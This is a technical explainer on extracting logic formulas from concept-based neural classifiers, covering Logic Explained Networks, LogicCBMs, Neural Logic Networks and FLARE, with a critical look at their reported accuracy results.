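This is a valid first-order formula, but it uses very little of first-order logic. It has one variable, and each predicate applies to a single object. For any particular photograph, we can drop the x and get the same answer from a formula of propositional logic, which combines yes/no statements using AND, OR and NOT. The quantifier adds only the claim that the same formula holds for every photograph.

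First-order logic can also describe relations between objects. "There is a bird y that is smaller than x and sits next to it" needs a second variable and predicates that apply to two objects. The extraction can't produce such a rule, because each column of the truth table records a property of one sample. It could use "has a smaller bird next to it" only as a single concept that somebody had already defined and labelled.

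The "for every" also covers inputs outside the data. For images, Barbiero and colleagues let x range over the whole input space, but the procedure uses only the samples in the table. If the table has no contradictions and the formula includes all the positive minterms, the formula agrees with the network on those samples. Its agreement with the network on other inputs has to be measured.

### If, only if, or both

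Ciravegna and colleagues allow three types of rule in *Logic Explained Networks*: IF, ONLY IF and IFF ("if and only if"). In the usual logical reading, an IF rule gives a sufficient condition for the class, an ONLY IF rule gives a necessary condition, and an IFF rule gives a condition that is both. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) give an example of each in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*.

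The type of rule depends on which mistakes the loss penalizes. The table gives a simple loss for each type, where y is the true label (0 or 1) and f is the network's output (between 0 and 1).

| Rule type | Example | Mistake it rules out | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF | nose ∧ lips → human | Condition true, class false | max(0, f − y) |
| ONLY IF | human → hands ∧ head | Class true, condition false | max(0, y − f) |
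| IFF | snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf | Both | \|f − y\|, or cross-entropy |

Suppose a sample belongs to the class and the network outputs 0.3. The IF loss is 0, because a sufficient condition need not cover every member of the class. The ONLY IF loss is 0.7, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. If the sample does not belong to the class, the same output gives an IF loss of 0.3, an ONLY IF loss of 0 and a cross-entropy of 0.36. A network could bring the IF loss to zero by always outputting 0, and the ONLY IF loss to zero by always outputting 1, so neither loss is enough by itself to produce a useful rule. An IFF loss penalizes both kinds of mistake, so a network cannot bring it to zero by giving the same output for every sample.

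The wolf rule in the table is meant to show how a formula can expose a fault in a classifier. A classifier that recognises wolves by snow and trees has learned the backgrounds of its training photographs.

Barbiero and colleagues trained their entropy-based networks with cross-entropy and wrote all the extracted formulas with ↔, so their experiments use the IFF type. But step 7 can turn an IFF rule into an IF rule. Suppose the network classifies five patterns as positive, the table has no contradictions, and the validation step keeps three of the patterns. On the samples in the table, the network classifies a sample as positive whenever the formula is true, but it also classifies some samples as positive when the formula is false.

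The intensive-care formulas show that ↔ can't always be taken literally. The formula for patients who recover is no liver disease, no stroke and no malignancy. An old patient with an abnormal amount of fluid and none of these three conditions satisfies both this formula and the one for patients who do not recover. A younger patient with liver disease but no malignancy satisfies neither. Although the two classes are opposites, each has its own head and truth table, and no step in the procedure makes the two formulas exclude each other.

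### The same steps in the library

The torch-explain library extracts the formula for a single class with `explain_class` and handles all classes with `explain_classes`. Its reference page, PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*, lists options that correspond to most of the steps above.

| Step | Option | Default for one class | Default for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the concept scores | `c_threshold` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
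| Round the network's output | `y_threshold` | 0 | 0 |
| Limit the concepts in a minterm | `max_minterm_complexity` | no limit | 1,000 |
| Limit the minterms to combine | `topk_explanations` | 3 | 1,000 |
| Try every combination of them | `try_all` | yes | no |
| Simplify the minterms | `simplify` | no | no |

In the library's current example, the output threshold of 0 has the same effect as the paper's 0.5. The network returns a raw number that can be negative, and the loss function converts it into a probability with a sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5. The two thresholds are equivalent only for networks trained this way. The *LENs tutorial* for the older PyTorch Explain uses a loss that applies a softmax across the classes instead. With two classes, raw outputs of 3 and 1 then become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but both raw outputs are above 0. A user who trains a network like this and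 keeps the default threshold could get a table in which a sample belongs to both classes.

The limit on minterms can change the result too. The default is three, so `explain_class` can't return the five-part rule for even digits unless the user raises it. Trying every combination is practical with three minterms, which can be combined in seven ways, but impossible with 1,000, which is why `explain_classes` leaves this search off. The search also goes beyond step 7, which adds minterms one at a time and never removes one.

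Both functions accept separate training and validation samples. The older tutorial passes the same four rows of XOR as both, which is reasonable when only four patterns exist. On real data, using the same samples for both would let step 7 keep minterms that fit the training samples by accident.

Unlike Quine–McCluskey, the library's simplification can evidently remove literals even when the shorter formula means something different. PyTorch Explain's *Get logic explanations from the neural model*, an older reference page, describes an option that permits simplification only if the simplified formula reaches 100% accuracy. This condition would be pointless if simplification never changed which samples a formula covers.

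This may explain the short rule for non-electoral democracies, which is true when at least one of five concepts is false. The rule covers 31 of the 32 possible patterns. Exact simplification would have produced it only if all 31 patterns appeared in the data and the procedure kept every one. The software more likely shortened individual minterms to one literal each. A shortened minterm also covers patterns that no sample showed, so patterns missing from the table, which initially count as false, can become true once the software removes literals.

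## Which other networks yield rules over concepts, and how do they differ?

The truth-table recipe gives a readable formula for any network over concepts, with or without an entropy layer, as long as each class, or each prediction, depends on few concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues describe three other LENs: ψ, μ and ReLU networks. All three shrink the weights with an L1 penalty and then prune, or discard, the weak connections that remain. They differ mainly in what they prune.

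| Network | Penalty | What pruning removes | Source of the class formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | Entropy of each class's concept shares | Weak concepts, from the formula only | One truth table per class |
| ψ | Strong L1 on all layers | All but a few inputs of every neuron | One truth table per neuron, merged |
| μ | Strong L1 on the first layer | Weak concepts, from the whole network | One truth table per output |
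| ReLU | Mild L1 on all layers | Weak concepts, from one example's minterm | One minterm per example, joined with OR |

### ψ networks: a formula for every neuron

The ψ network comes from 2020 work by Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, who placed a second network on top of an object classifier. Every neuron, including the hidden ones, has a sigmoid output between 0 and 1, which the rule extraction can round to a truth value. Halfway through training, pruning keeps only a fixed number of each neuron's strongest incoming connections, and the rest of training adjusts their weights. Ciravegna and colleagues suggest keeping 2 to 9 connections per neuron, a range they take from research on human memory.

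A neuron with two inputs has a truth table of four rows, and one with nine inputs has 512, so each neuron can have its own formula. Substituting the hidden neurons' formulas into the output neuron's formula gives a rule over concepts. For XOR, one hidden neuron can learn ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ and another c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, and the output neuron joins them with OR. A reader can therefore check every step of the computation, which no other LEN allows.

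With two inputs per neuron and one hidden layer, the network can use at most four concepts to predict a class, even if the task requires more. More layers would raise this limit, but they make the formulas harder to merge. For example, if the output neuron needs the negation of a hidden neuron that computes (c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₃ ∧ c₄), the merged formula needs four ANDs instead of two.

The extraction also rounds the hidden neurons, so rounding can cause contradictions in a truth table at every layer, not only at the concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues attribute the ψ networks' poor classification accuracy to strict pruning, but on their four classification tasks these networks came within three percentage points of the most accurate LEN. The loss in formula accuracy was larger.

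### μ networks: the same concepts for every output

A μ network does not limit the number of inputs to its hidden neurons. Network-level pruning computes the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the weights leaving each concept, and deletes concepts whose norm is less than half the largest. A user can instead fix the number of concepts to keep. The hidden neurons no longer have readable formulas, but the network as a whole does.

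Pruning a μ network changes the network itself, whereas the cut in the entropy-based network affects only the formula. The μ network can no longer use a pruned concept, so if that concept was necessary, the network's ordinary test accuracy falls.

All outputs of a network share the surviving concepts, so the formulas would grow long with many classes. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore train one small yes/no network per class. For the birds, they train 200 networks with no shared layers, each of which must identify one species that makes up about 0.5% of the photographs.

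### ReLU networks: a different cut for every example

The ReLU network leaves the trained network intact and prunes only a simplified copy that holds for one example. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For a given input, the inactive units contribute nothing, and each active unit is an ordinary affine map. A chain of affine maps is itself affine:

W₂(W₁c + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)c + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

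The whole network therefore collapses, for that input, into one weight per concept and a constant. Take an invented class and three concepts: a yellow forehead (c₁), a black primary colour (c₂) and a white belly (c₃). The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, 2c₁ + 2c₂ − 3) and h₂ = max(0, 2c₃ − 0.4c₁ − 1),

and it answers yes when z = 4h₁ + 4h₂ − 1 is positive. The table shows the collapse for three photographs. Example-level pruning then drops concepts whose collapsed weight, ignoring its sign, is less than half the largest.

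| Scores c₁, c₂, c₃ | Active units | Collapsed network | z | Minterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | h₁ | z = 8c₁ + 8c₂ − 13 | 1.40 | c₁ ∧ c₂ |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | h₂ | z = −1.6c₁ + 8c₃ − 5 | 2.04 | c₃ |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | h₁ and h₂ | z = 6.4c₁ + 8c₂ + 8c₃ − 17 | 2.36 | c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ |

Joining the three minterms with OR and simplifying gives (c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ c₃. This formula matches the network on all eight combinations of 0 and 1.

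The formula can disagree with the network. If the weight −0.4 in h₂ were −0.9, the collapsed map for the second photograph would be −3.6c₁ + 8c₃ − 5. Pruning would still drop c₁, since 3.6 is less than half of 8, so the minterm would still be c₃ and the formula would accept every bird with a white belly. But the network would reject a bird with a yellow forehead, a white belly and no black primary colour, because z would be −0.6. The collapsed map is exact only while the same units stay active, and pruning makes it approximate even then.

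Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an example's minterm may not hold for the rest of its class. They rate the ReLU network highest of the three for learning capacity and lowest for interpretability. The μ network is their preferred compromise, with the best-rated explanations and nearly the capacity of an unconstrained network.

### LogicCBMs: logic gates between concepts and classes

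All the LENs compute with ordinary weighted sums, and their formulas are extracted from the result. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) instead puts logic gates inside the label head. Its example is the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on its surroundings, a pattern that XOR can describe but a linear head cannot.

A LogicCBM keeps the usual concept encoder and adds a layer of logic neurons. Each neuron takes the scores a and b of two concepts and computes soft versions of all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. There are 16 because each of the four rows of a truth table can hold a 0 or a 1. Soft AND is ab, soft OR is a + b − ab, and soft XOR is a + b − 2ab. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, these formulas give 0.18, 0.92 and 0.74. When both scores are 0 or 1, the formulas agree with ordinary logic.

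The neuron also learns 16 gate weights that sum to 1. It multiplies each gate's result by its weight and outputs the largest product. A final linear layer sums the neurons' outputs for each class. Gradient descent trains the whole model, including the encoder, with the usual losses for concepts and classes.

The result is a set of small predicates, such as "grey primary colour XOR olive belly" for the grasshopper sparrow, each with a weight for every class. A predicate can safely be read as a single gate only when one gate has nearly all the weight. Suppose a neuron gives XOR a weight of 0.6 and AND a weight of 0.4. It outputs 0.6 when exactly one concept is present and 0.4 when both are, so it behaves like neither gate. No term in the loss pushes the weights towards a single gate. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) avoids this mismatch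 by training the network with soft mixtures of gates, then using one hard gate per neuron for prediction.

Vemuri and colleagues tested LogicCBMs on the bird dataset, on photographs of 50 animal species (AwA2) and on images of 100 classes of everyday objects (CIFAR-100). The table compares the accuracy of LogicCBMs with that of two other label heads, one linear and one with a hidden layer.

| Label head | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Objects (CIFAR-100) |
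|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| LogicCBM, 8 gates | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

The version with eight gates keeps AND, OR, the two constants, the two concepts and their negations, and drops the other gates, including XOR and implication. Vemuri and colleagues take its lower accuracy as evidence that a variety of gates matters. But on the bird data its accuracy is also 12 points lower than that of the linear head, which has no gates, so a lack of expressive gates cannot be the whole explanation.

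The predicates are also harder to interpret because Vemuri and colleagues paired the concepts at random, which worked as well as learning the pairs. Their bird experiments use 312 concepts, which form 48,516 possible pairs, but the model has only 250 logic neurons. If two particular concepts define a species together, the chance that some neuron receives both is about 0.5%. If the pairs were drawn independently, about a fifth of the concepts would reach no neuron. High accuracy under these conditions suggests that many overlapping predicates together carry enough information to identify a species, not that the model has found the combination that defines it.

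Vemuri and colleagues tested LogicCBMs on synthetic images of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders in which each class follows a known logical rule, and the model recovered the reported rules with no errors. For the XOR of three concepts, it returns c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃, while a formula restricted to AND, OR and NOT needs four ANDs of three literals. These synthetic tasks have few concepts, and the predicates are themselves the classes, so there is no linear layer between the logic and the predicted class.

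Logic layers can be stacked to combine more than two concepts, but accuracy on the bird data fell from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three, although the layers also became narrower.

### Does the gain come from the logic?

LogicCBM did less well in an outside test. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared label heads on birds, scenes and skin lesions, training each head once on annotated concepts and once on predicted ones. LogicCBM scored below logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in all six settings. With predicted bird concepts, its F1 score averaged over the classes was 38.5%, against 43.6% for logistic regression.

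Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained the encoder first and then fitted the heads to its output, while Vemuri and colleagues trained everything together. Joint training lets the encoder adapt its concept scores to suit the gates, so part of the LogicCBM's advantage may come from those scores rather than from the logic applied to them.

Other figures from Vemuri and colleagues support this explanation. Their bird model multiplies the concept loss by only 0.01, so training does little to make the concept scores match their labels. Raising the factor to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 47.2%, and raising it to 1 lowered accuracy to 41.9%. If high accuracy depends on letting the scores differ from their labels, a neuron labelled "grey XOR olive" may be responding to something other than grey and olive.

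Vemuri and colleagues also compared a LogicCBM directly with a LEN, the ψ network. They trained both on the annotated bird concepts, without an image encoder, and the LogicCBM reached 64% accuracy while the ψ network reached 51%. The encoder therefore cannot explain the difference. However, the ψ network is the LEN most limited in what it can learn, and the comparison did not include the μ network or the entropy-based network, so the result does not show that built-in gates outperform LENs in general.

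### Neural Logic Networks: layers of AND and OR

A LogicCBM still classifies with a weighted sum. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum as well, so the whole network has the form of a DNF formula. A layer of AND nodes, which can negate their inputs, feeds a layer of OR nodes, one per class. Each AND node is a rule, and an example is assigned to a class if it satisfies any of that class's rules.

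Each weight Aⱼ of an AND node lies between −1 and 1 and has a probabilistic meaning. A weight of 0.8 means that the concept is necessary for the rule with probability 0.8. A weight of −0.8 means the same for the concept's absence, and 0 means that the concept is irrelevant. The node multiplies one factor per concept:

- 1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ) if the weight is positive;
- 1 − |Aⱼ|cⱼ if the weight is negative.

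The AND node then multiplies the product by a bias, *a*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any necessary conditions missing from the data also hold. With full weights and no unobserved causes, the OR node subtracts each rule's output from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1, so rules with outputs of 0.7 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88.

Suppose a rule has weights of 1 for a yellow forehead, 0.8 for a black primary colour and −0.5 for a white belly, and a bias of 1. For a photograph with scores of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.03, the output is 0.97 × 0.952 × 0.985, or 0.91. If the score for a white belly were 0.9, the last factor would be 0.55 and the output 0.51. Such a rule is hard to put into words because it only partly requires the belly not to be white.

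For this reason, Perreault and colleagues round every weight to −1, 0 or 1 after training. They round one weight at a time, holding the others fixed, and keep whichever value gives the lower loss on the data. For the white-bellied bird, rounding −0.5 to −1 would lower the rule's output to 0.09 (with the second weight rounded to 1), and rounding it to 0 would raise the output to 0.91. They then retrain the biases, delete weights that do not reduce the loss, and set each rule's bias to the share of the examples it covers that belong to the class. A final rule can therefore come with a reliability, such as 90%.

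Multiplying the factors assumes that the concepts in a layer are independent once the input is known. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that this is false in most practical cases, but an exact calculation would take too long. The assumption does not matter when all inputs are 0 or 1, the weights are whole numbers and no conditions are missing, because the node then computes exact logic.

They tested the method on tables of named features, not on concepts from images. It did best on tic-tac-toe. Given only final board positions and whether × had won, the network recovered exactly the eight winning lines, with an F1 score of 100%. The table compares the method with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which has similar AND and OR nodes but ends in a linear layer.

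| Task | F1, Neural Logic Network | F1, RRL | Rules, Neural Logic Network | Rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe: has × won? | 100% | 100% | 8 | 314 |
| Chess endgame: can White win? | 99.3% | 99.5% | 9 | 462 |
| Monk's problem 2: a synthetic logic puzzle | 79.2% | 95.3% | 19 | 101 |
| Adult: is a person's income high? | 65.4% | 80.3% | 69 | 2,855 |
| Balance scale: which side goes down? | 57.5% | 73.9% | 94 | 692 |

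The Neural Logic Network, which uses only logic, performs competitively when a few rules describe the task and worse otherwise. For example, predicting which way a balance scale tips only requires comparing weight times distance on each side, but expressing this as rules would take 625 separate cases. The second Monk's problem can be expressed in 15 rules, but the network recovered only 53% of them. The RRL was far more accurate on this problem but recovered none of the rules.

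Perreault and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to training. A product of many numbers below 1 is close to 0, and so are its gradients, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. The rounding step is also slow because it tests the weights one by one against the data. Different runs can also find different rules. For example, one tic-tac-toe model replaced the rules for the two diagonals with rules that × wins if a diagonal has no ○ on it. Perreault and colleagues did not include a LEN among their baselines, so their results do not show how the method compares with an entropy-based network.

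### How much work do the rules do?

The RRL's accuracy may come mostly from weighting many rules, whether or not the rules are right. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this on 42 tabular datasets. They refitted only the weights of the RRL's learned rules with logistic regression, which raised its average F1 score from 67.0% to 71.3%. They then fitted weights in the same way to the leaves of 30 random trees, which amount to rules that no one had searched for, and reached 72.2%.

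Their own model, FLARE, follows from this finding. Each rule is an AND of up to three conditions, and its truth value is the product of the conditions' truth values. The score of class c is

s_c = b_c + w₁_c T₁ + w₂_c T₂ + …,

where T is the truth value of a rule and w is the number of points, positive or negative, that the rule gives to the class. As a label head, FLARE scored about the same as logistic regression on bird and scene concepts and beat the other rule-based heads in five of the six settings. In the experiment on the value of searching for rules, an earlier version with 960 rules for about a hundred concepts did no better on the birds with searched rules (39.1%) than with random ones (39.5%).

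But a weighted set of rules can classify perfectly even when most of the true rules are missing from it. On four synthetic tasks where each class is a known AND of concepts, that version reached an F1 score of 100% with both searched and random rules. Some rule in the model matched the true AND in 90% of cases with search, but in only 42% without it.

However, giving up the weighted sum hurts performance. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez let each rule add points to only one class, as in a traditional rule set, F1 fell by 5 to 28 points on the datasets they tried with more than two classes. Strict conjunctions are also sensitive to encoder errors. If each of ten concepts is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 60% of the time, whereas a weighted sum can still give the right class when one concept is wrong. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*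 (2026), Deep Concept Reasoner, which generates a separate rule for each example, reached only 19.8% on the bird task, against 81.7% for a black box. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) attributes the model's difficulties on another visual task to noisy perception and a large number of concepts.

### A formula fitted to a network, or a formula that predicts

A LEN's class formula is fitted to the network's decisions after the network has made them, so the network would make the same predictions if nobody extracted the formula. A decision tree or a rounded Neural Logic Network uses its rules to compute its predictions, so changing a rule changes the predictions.

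The main advantage claimed for fitting a formula afterwards is that the network can have more capacity, because it can use hidden layers and graded scores. The formula can also stay short because it does not have to decide every case. The approach also extends to classifiers that were not designed to be explained. Ciravegna and colleagues train a LEN on a black-box classifier's outputs instead of the true labels, and the resulting formulas describe the black box, provided that its inputs and outputs have names people understand. With a different loss, the same networks can group unlabelled examples and give a formula for each group.

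The main claim for rules that make the prediction is that there is no gap between explanation and model. People can also work with such rules directly. Perreault and colleagues merged five networks for diagnosing kidney disease into one with 11 rules, then found four of these that classify all 400 patients in the dataset correctly. One of the four is that a patient with diabetes has the disease, which a doctor would recognise as a pattern in this small sample and not a medical law. They also reused rules for detecting network attacks as a starting point for distinguishing types of attack. Vemuri and colleagues claim that correcting the most misleading predicate in a LogicCBM raised the model's confidence in the true class by 0.52 on average in the cases where it fixed the prediction, compared with 0.21 for corrections to a linear head.

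The written rule and the computation can still disagree when concept scores are soft. They are certain to agree only when the scores are exactly 0 or 1. A soft AND that multiplies two scores of 0.6 gives 0.36, which rounds to no, but a reader who rounds each score first gets yes. Ten scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.35, which also rounds to no. In LogicCBMs and FLARE, the individual rules contribute to the prediction, but the class depends on a weighted sum of hundreds of them, and no single formula defines when an input belongs to the class.

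A LEN's user can also close the gap by discarding the network and classifying with the extracted formulas, which then have to classify well on their own. An input may satisfy the formulas of several classes or of none, as with the intensive-care formulas, so the user needs a further rule for such cases.

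## How much accuracy is lost?

Replacing an ordinary neural network with extracted formulas can reduce accuracy at two steps. The entropy layer may make the network less accurate, and the formulas may be less accurate than the network they came from. Barbiero and colleagues tested both the networks and the formulas on four datasets, but they scored the two in different ways, so the second loss is harder to work out than the first.

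### Four datasets and five competitors

| Dataset | Prediction | Concepts | Source of the concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Does an intensive-care patient recover or die? | 90 | Medical records, sorted into categories |
| V-Dem | Is a country an electoral democracy? | 82 | A network applied to 483 more detailed indicators |
| MNIST | Is a handwritten digit even or odd? | 10 | An image network |
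| CUB | Which of 200 species is the bird? | 108 | An image network |

MIMIC-II is a public database of 40,426 intensive care admissions from 32,536 patients. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) describes the political systems of 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. For the digits and the birds, the concept encoder is a ResNet10, a small image-recognition network that Barbiero and colleagues trained from scratch.

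The experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every result is an average over the five runs. The number after ± is the standard error, which measures how much the average could vary by chance.

The entropy-based network had five competitors:

- A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes/no questions to a leaf, which gives the class.
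- A Bayesian rule list (BRL) is a chain of if–then–else rules. The software collects combinations of concepts that occur often and then uses Bayesian statistics to choose the list.
- The ψ network is the LEN that prunes nearly all the inputs of every neuron.
- The unconstrained neural network has no entropy layer and yields no formulas.
- A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, which are too numerous to read. It uses the same concepts as the entropy-based network.

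The table gives model accuracy in percent.

| Model | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | 79.05 ± 1.35 | 94.51 ± 0.48 | 99.81 ± 0.02 | 92.95 ± 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 77.53 ± 1.45 | 85.61 ± 0.57 | 99.75 ± 0.01 | 81.62 ± 1.17 |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.40 ± 1.22 | 91.23 ± 0.75 | 99.80 ± 0.02 | 90.79 ± 0.34 |
| ψ network | 77.19 ± 1.64 | 89.77 ± 2.07 | 99.79 ± 0.03 | 91.92 ± 0.27 |
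| Unconstrained network | 77.81 ± 2.45 | 94.53 ± 1.17 | 99.72 ± 0.03 | 93.10 ± 0.51 |
| Random forest | 78.88 ± 2.25 | 93.08 ± 0.44 | 99.96 ± 0.01 | 91.88 ± 0.36 |

### The cost of the entropy layer

The average accuracies of the entropy-based network and the unconstrained one differ by at most 1.24 points. That largest difference is on MIMIC-II, where the entropy-based network is more accurate. These averages are consistent with the claim that the method matches black-box performance.

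These results are also consistent with a small loss. If the errors of the two averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.35² + 2.45²), or 2.8 points, on MIMIC-II and 1.3 points on V-Dem. With this much variation, five runs could easily fail to show a true loss of two points on either dataset.

MIMIC-II and V-Dem are also the only datasets where the comparison isolates the effect of the entropy-based layer, because the unconstrained network there is the same network with an ordinary first layer. On MNIST and CUB, the unconstrained network predicts the class directly from the image, so it differs from the entropy-based pipeline in both its input and its training labels. On MNIST, for instance, the digit encoder learned from labels for all ten digits, while the unconstrained network learned only from "even" and "odd".

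The random forest shows how much the concepts themselves can contribute. On MNIST, it was wrong on 0.04% of the images, compared with 0.19% for the entropy-based network, which used the same concepts, and 0.28% for the unconstrained network, which worked from pixels. The entropy-based network therefore made almost five times as many errors as the forest. On the birds, however, it was 1.07 points more accurate than the forest. A better-controlled test on both image datasets would give the same concept scores to a label head with an ordinary first layer.

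Even where the comparison is clean, the penalty was weak. The entropy of 82 shares is at most ln 82, about 4.4, so with two classes and λ = 0.00001, the penalty on V-Dem could add at most 0.00009 to the loss. On MIMIC-II, where λ was 0.001, it could add at most 0.009. By comparison, even a correct answer given with a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.11. Reducing the penalty could therefore offset only a small increase in prediction error, so a large loss of accuracy would have been surprising.

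Even the higher values of λ that Barbiero and colleagues tried on V-Dem had only minor effects. But none of these results shows how much accuracy is lost by limiting the model to a few concepts when a class depends on many. Measuring that would require raising λ until accuracy falls and recording how many concepts remain at each step.

### Was the contest with the readable models fair?

The entropy-based network was more accurate than the decision tree, the rule list and the ψ network on every dataset. On MNIST the margins were at most 0.06 points, and on MIMIC-II its 1.5-point lead over the tree was smaller than the standard error of about 2.0 points for the difference. It clearly beat the tree and the rule list on V-Dem, by 8.9 and 3.3 points respectively, and on the bird dataset, by 11.3 and 2.2.

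Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 5 or 30, depending on the dataset. A tree of depth 5 has at most 2⁵ = 32 leaves and could predict at most 32 of the 200 bird species, so the tree that reached 81.62% on the birds must have had the larger limit. Thirty-two leaves may be enough for a yes/no task, but a tree has to use some of them to approximate any rule that adds up evidence from many concepts.

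Some limit on tree depth makes sense when comparing readable models. A deeper tree might classify better, but its rules would be longer, and an unreadable tree is no alternative to a short formula. The results are weaker evidence that neural networks classify better than trees in general. On V-Dem, the random forest came within 1.5 points of the entropy-based network, although a forest also benefits from averaging many trees, which a single deep tree cannot do.

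The rule lists had a different disadvantage, because Barbiero and colleagues ran them without tuning but searched for good values of τ and λ for their own network. Tuning might close part of a gap of two or three points, but the lack of it is less likely to explain the network's whole lead over the decision trees on the bird data.

Barbiero and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that the network does better because neural networks have smooth decision functions, which tend to generalise better than rules. The ψ network also has a smooth decision function, yet it averaged 1.5 points below the rule list on V-Dem. A random forest is not smooth, since its output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold, but it was the most accurate model on MNIST. Their explanation that strict pruning and penalties weakened the ψ network's results is more convincing.

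This table omits the μ and ReLU networks, which have fewer restrictions than the ψ network and are therefore closer rivals to the entropy-based network. In tests by Ciravegna and colleagues, neither beat the ψ network by more than three points. The entropy-based network beats the ψ network by 4.7 points on V-Dem and by less than two points on the other three datasets. These margins are similar and come from separate experiments, so they do not establish that selecting concepts by entropy loses less accuracy than the pruning in a μ network.

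### Training time

Barbiero and colleagues also timed each method from the start of training to the finished formula. The entropy-based network took slightly longer than a decision tree, but was 10 to 1,000 times faster than the rule lists and the ψ networks.

This measure excludes the time spent searching for τ and λ. Trying ten combinations means training ten networks, whereas the trees and rule lists were not tuned. The times also depend on the software. The trees came from scikit-learn, a widely used and heavily optimised library, while the rule lists came from a much smaller project. A difference of three orders of magnitude is too large for tuning alone to cancel, but whether the entropy-based network or the trees are faster matters little in practice when both are quick.

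### Why the bird results are so high

The accuracies on the birds are high for every model in the table, and much higher than other researchers report for the same photographs.

| Source | Model | Accuracy on the birds |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiero and colleagues | Unconstrained network, from images | 93.1% |
| Barbiero and colleagues | Entropy-based network | 93.0% |
| Koh and colleagues | Standard network, from images | 82.5% |
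| *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* | Black box | 81.7% |
| Koh and colleagues | Concept bottleneck, trained together | 80.1% |
| Vemuri and colleagues | Concept bottleneck, linear head | 75.2% |
| *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* | Concept bottleneck, neural network heads | 70.4% to 75.5% |

The entropy layer cannot explain the difference, because the unconstrained network that works from images scores just as far above its counterparts. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 9,430 of the 11,788 photographs for training, while the usual split, which Vemuri and colleagues used, leaves 5,994. But Vemuri and colleagues used Inception V3, a considerably larger image network than ResNet10, so the extra photographs probably don't account for all of the 18-point gap between the concept-based models.

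The gap is even larger for the ψ network, which reached 91.92% here but 51% when Vemuri and colleagues tested it, although they gave it the annotated concepts instead of an encoder's predictions. Vemuri and colleagues used all 312 attributes, so the annotations differ, and cleaning the labels by species, as Koh and colleagues did, can make the task much easier. Vemuri and colleagues may also have trained or scored the network differently.

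Comparing the 93% accuracy with a figure from another paper does not give good evidence that the entropy-based network is better. Comparisons within the first table are safer, because whatever raised the bird results seems to have raised all of them. But if the concept scores make the species easy to identify, most label heads will do well, and the comparisons will be weak evidence of how much accuracy the entropy layer would lose on a harder problem.

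Recent experiments with harder versions of the bird task suggest that a head can do without hidden layers there and lose no accuracy. In the comparison by Vemuri and colleagues, the head with a hidden layer was 2.6 points less accurate than the linear one, although it had 250 hidden units and they trained it for about twice as long. So even if an entropy-based head matched an unconstrained head on these concepts, its extra layers would be justified only if it also beat a linear head.

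### The cost of replacing the network with formulas

For the formulas, Barbiero and colleagues report explanation accuracy, which is an average of F1 scores and not a share of correct answers.

| Dataset | Network: model accuracy | Formulas: explanation accuracy (average F1) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05% | 66.93% |
| V-Dem | 94.51% | 89.88% |
| MNIST | 99.81% | 99.62% |
| CUB | 92.95% | 95.24% |

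Subtracting one column from the other does not show that formulas lose 12 points on MIMIC-II or gain two on the birds.

The F1 score of a class combines precision, the share of the inputs assigned to the class that belong to it, with recall, the share of its members that the formula finds. It equals

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the members of the class that the formula accepts, FP the non-members it accepts, and FN the members it rejects. Correct rejections do not appear in the formula. This makes F1 useful for rare classes. A formula that rejects every photograph is right 99.5% of the time about a species that makes up 0.5% of the data, but its F1 score is 0.

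To see how far the two measures can diverge, take 100 invented patients, of whom 80 recover and 20 die, and a model that makes these predictions:

| | Predicted to recover | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 70 | 10 |
| Died | 11 | 9 |

The model classifies 79 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 79%. The F1 score is 140/161, or 87.0%, for recovery and 18/39, or 46.2%, for death, which gives an average of 66.6%. A single set of predictions therefore produces almost exactly the two numbers in the MIMIC-II row. A gap of 12 points can arise even when the formulas reproduce all of the network's predictions, though the real formulas may well classify worse than the real network.

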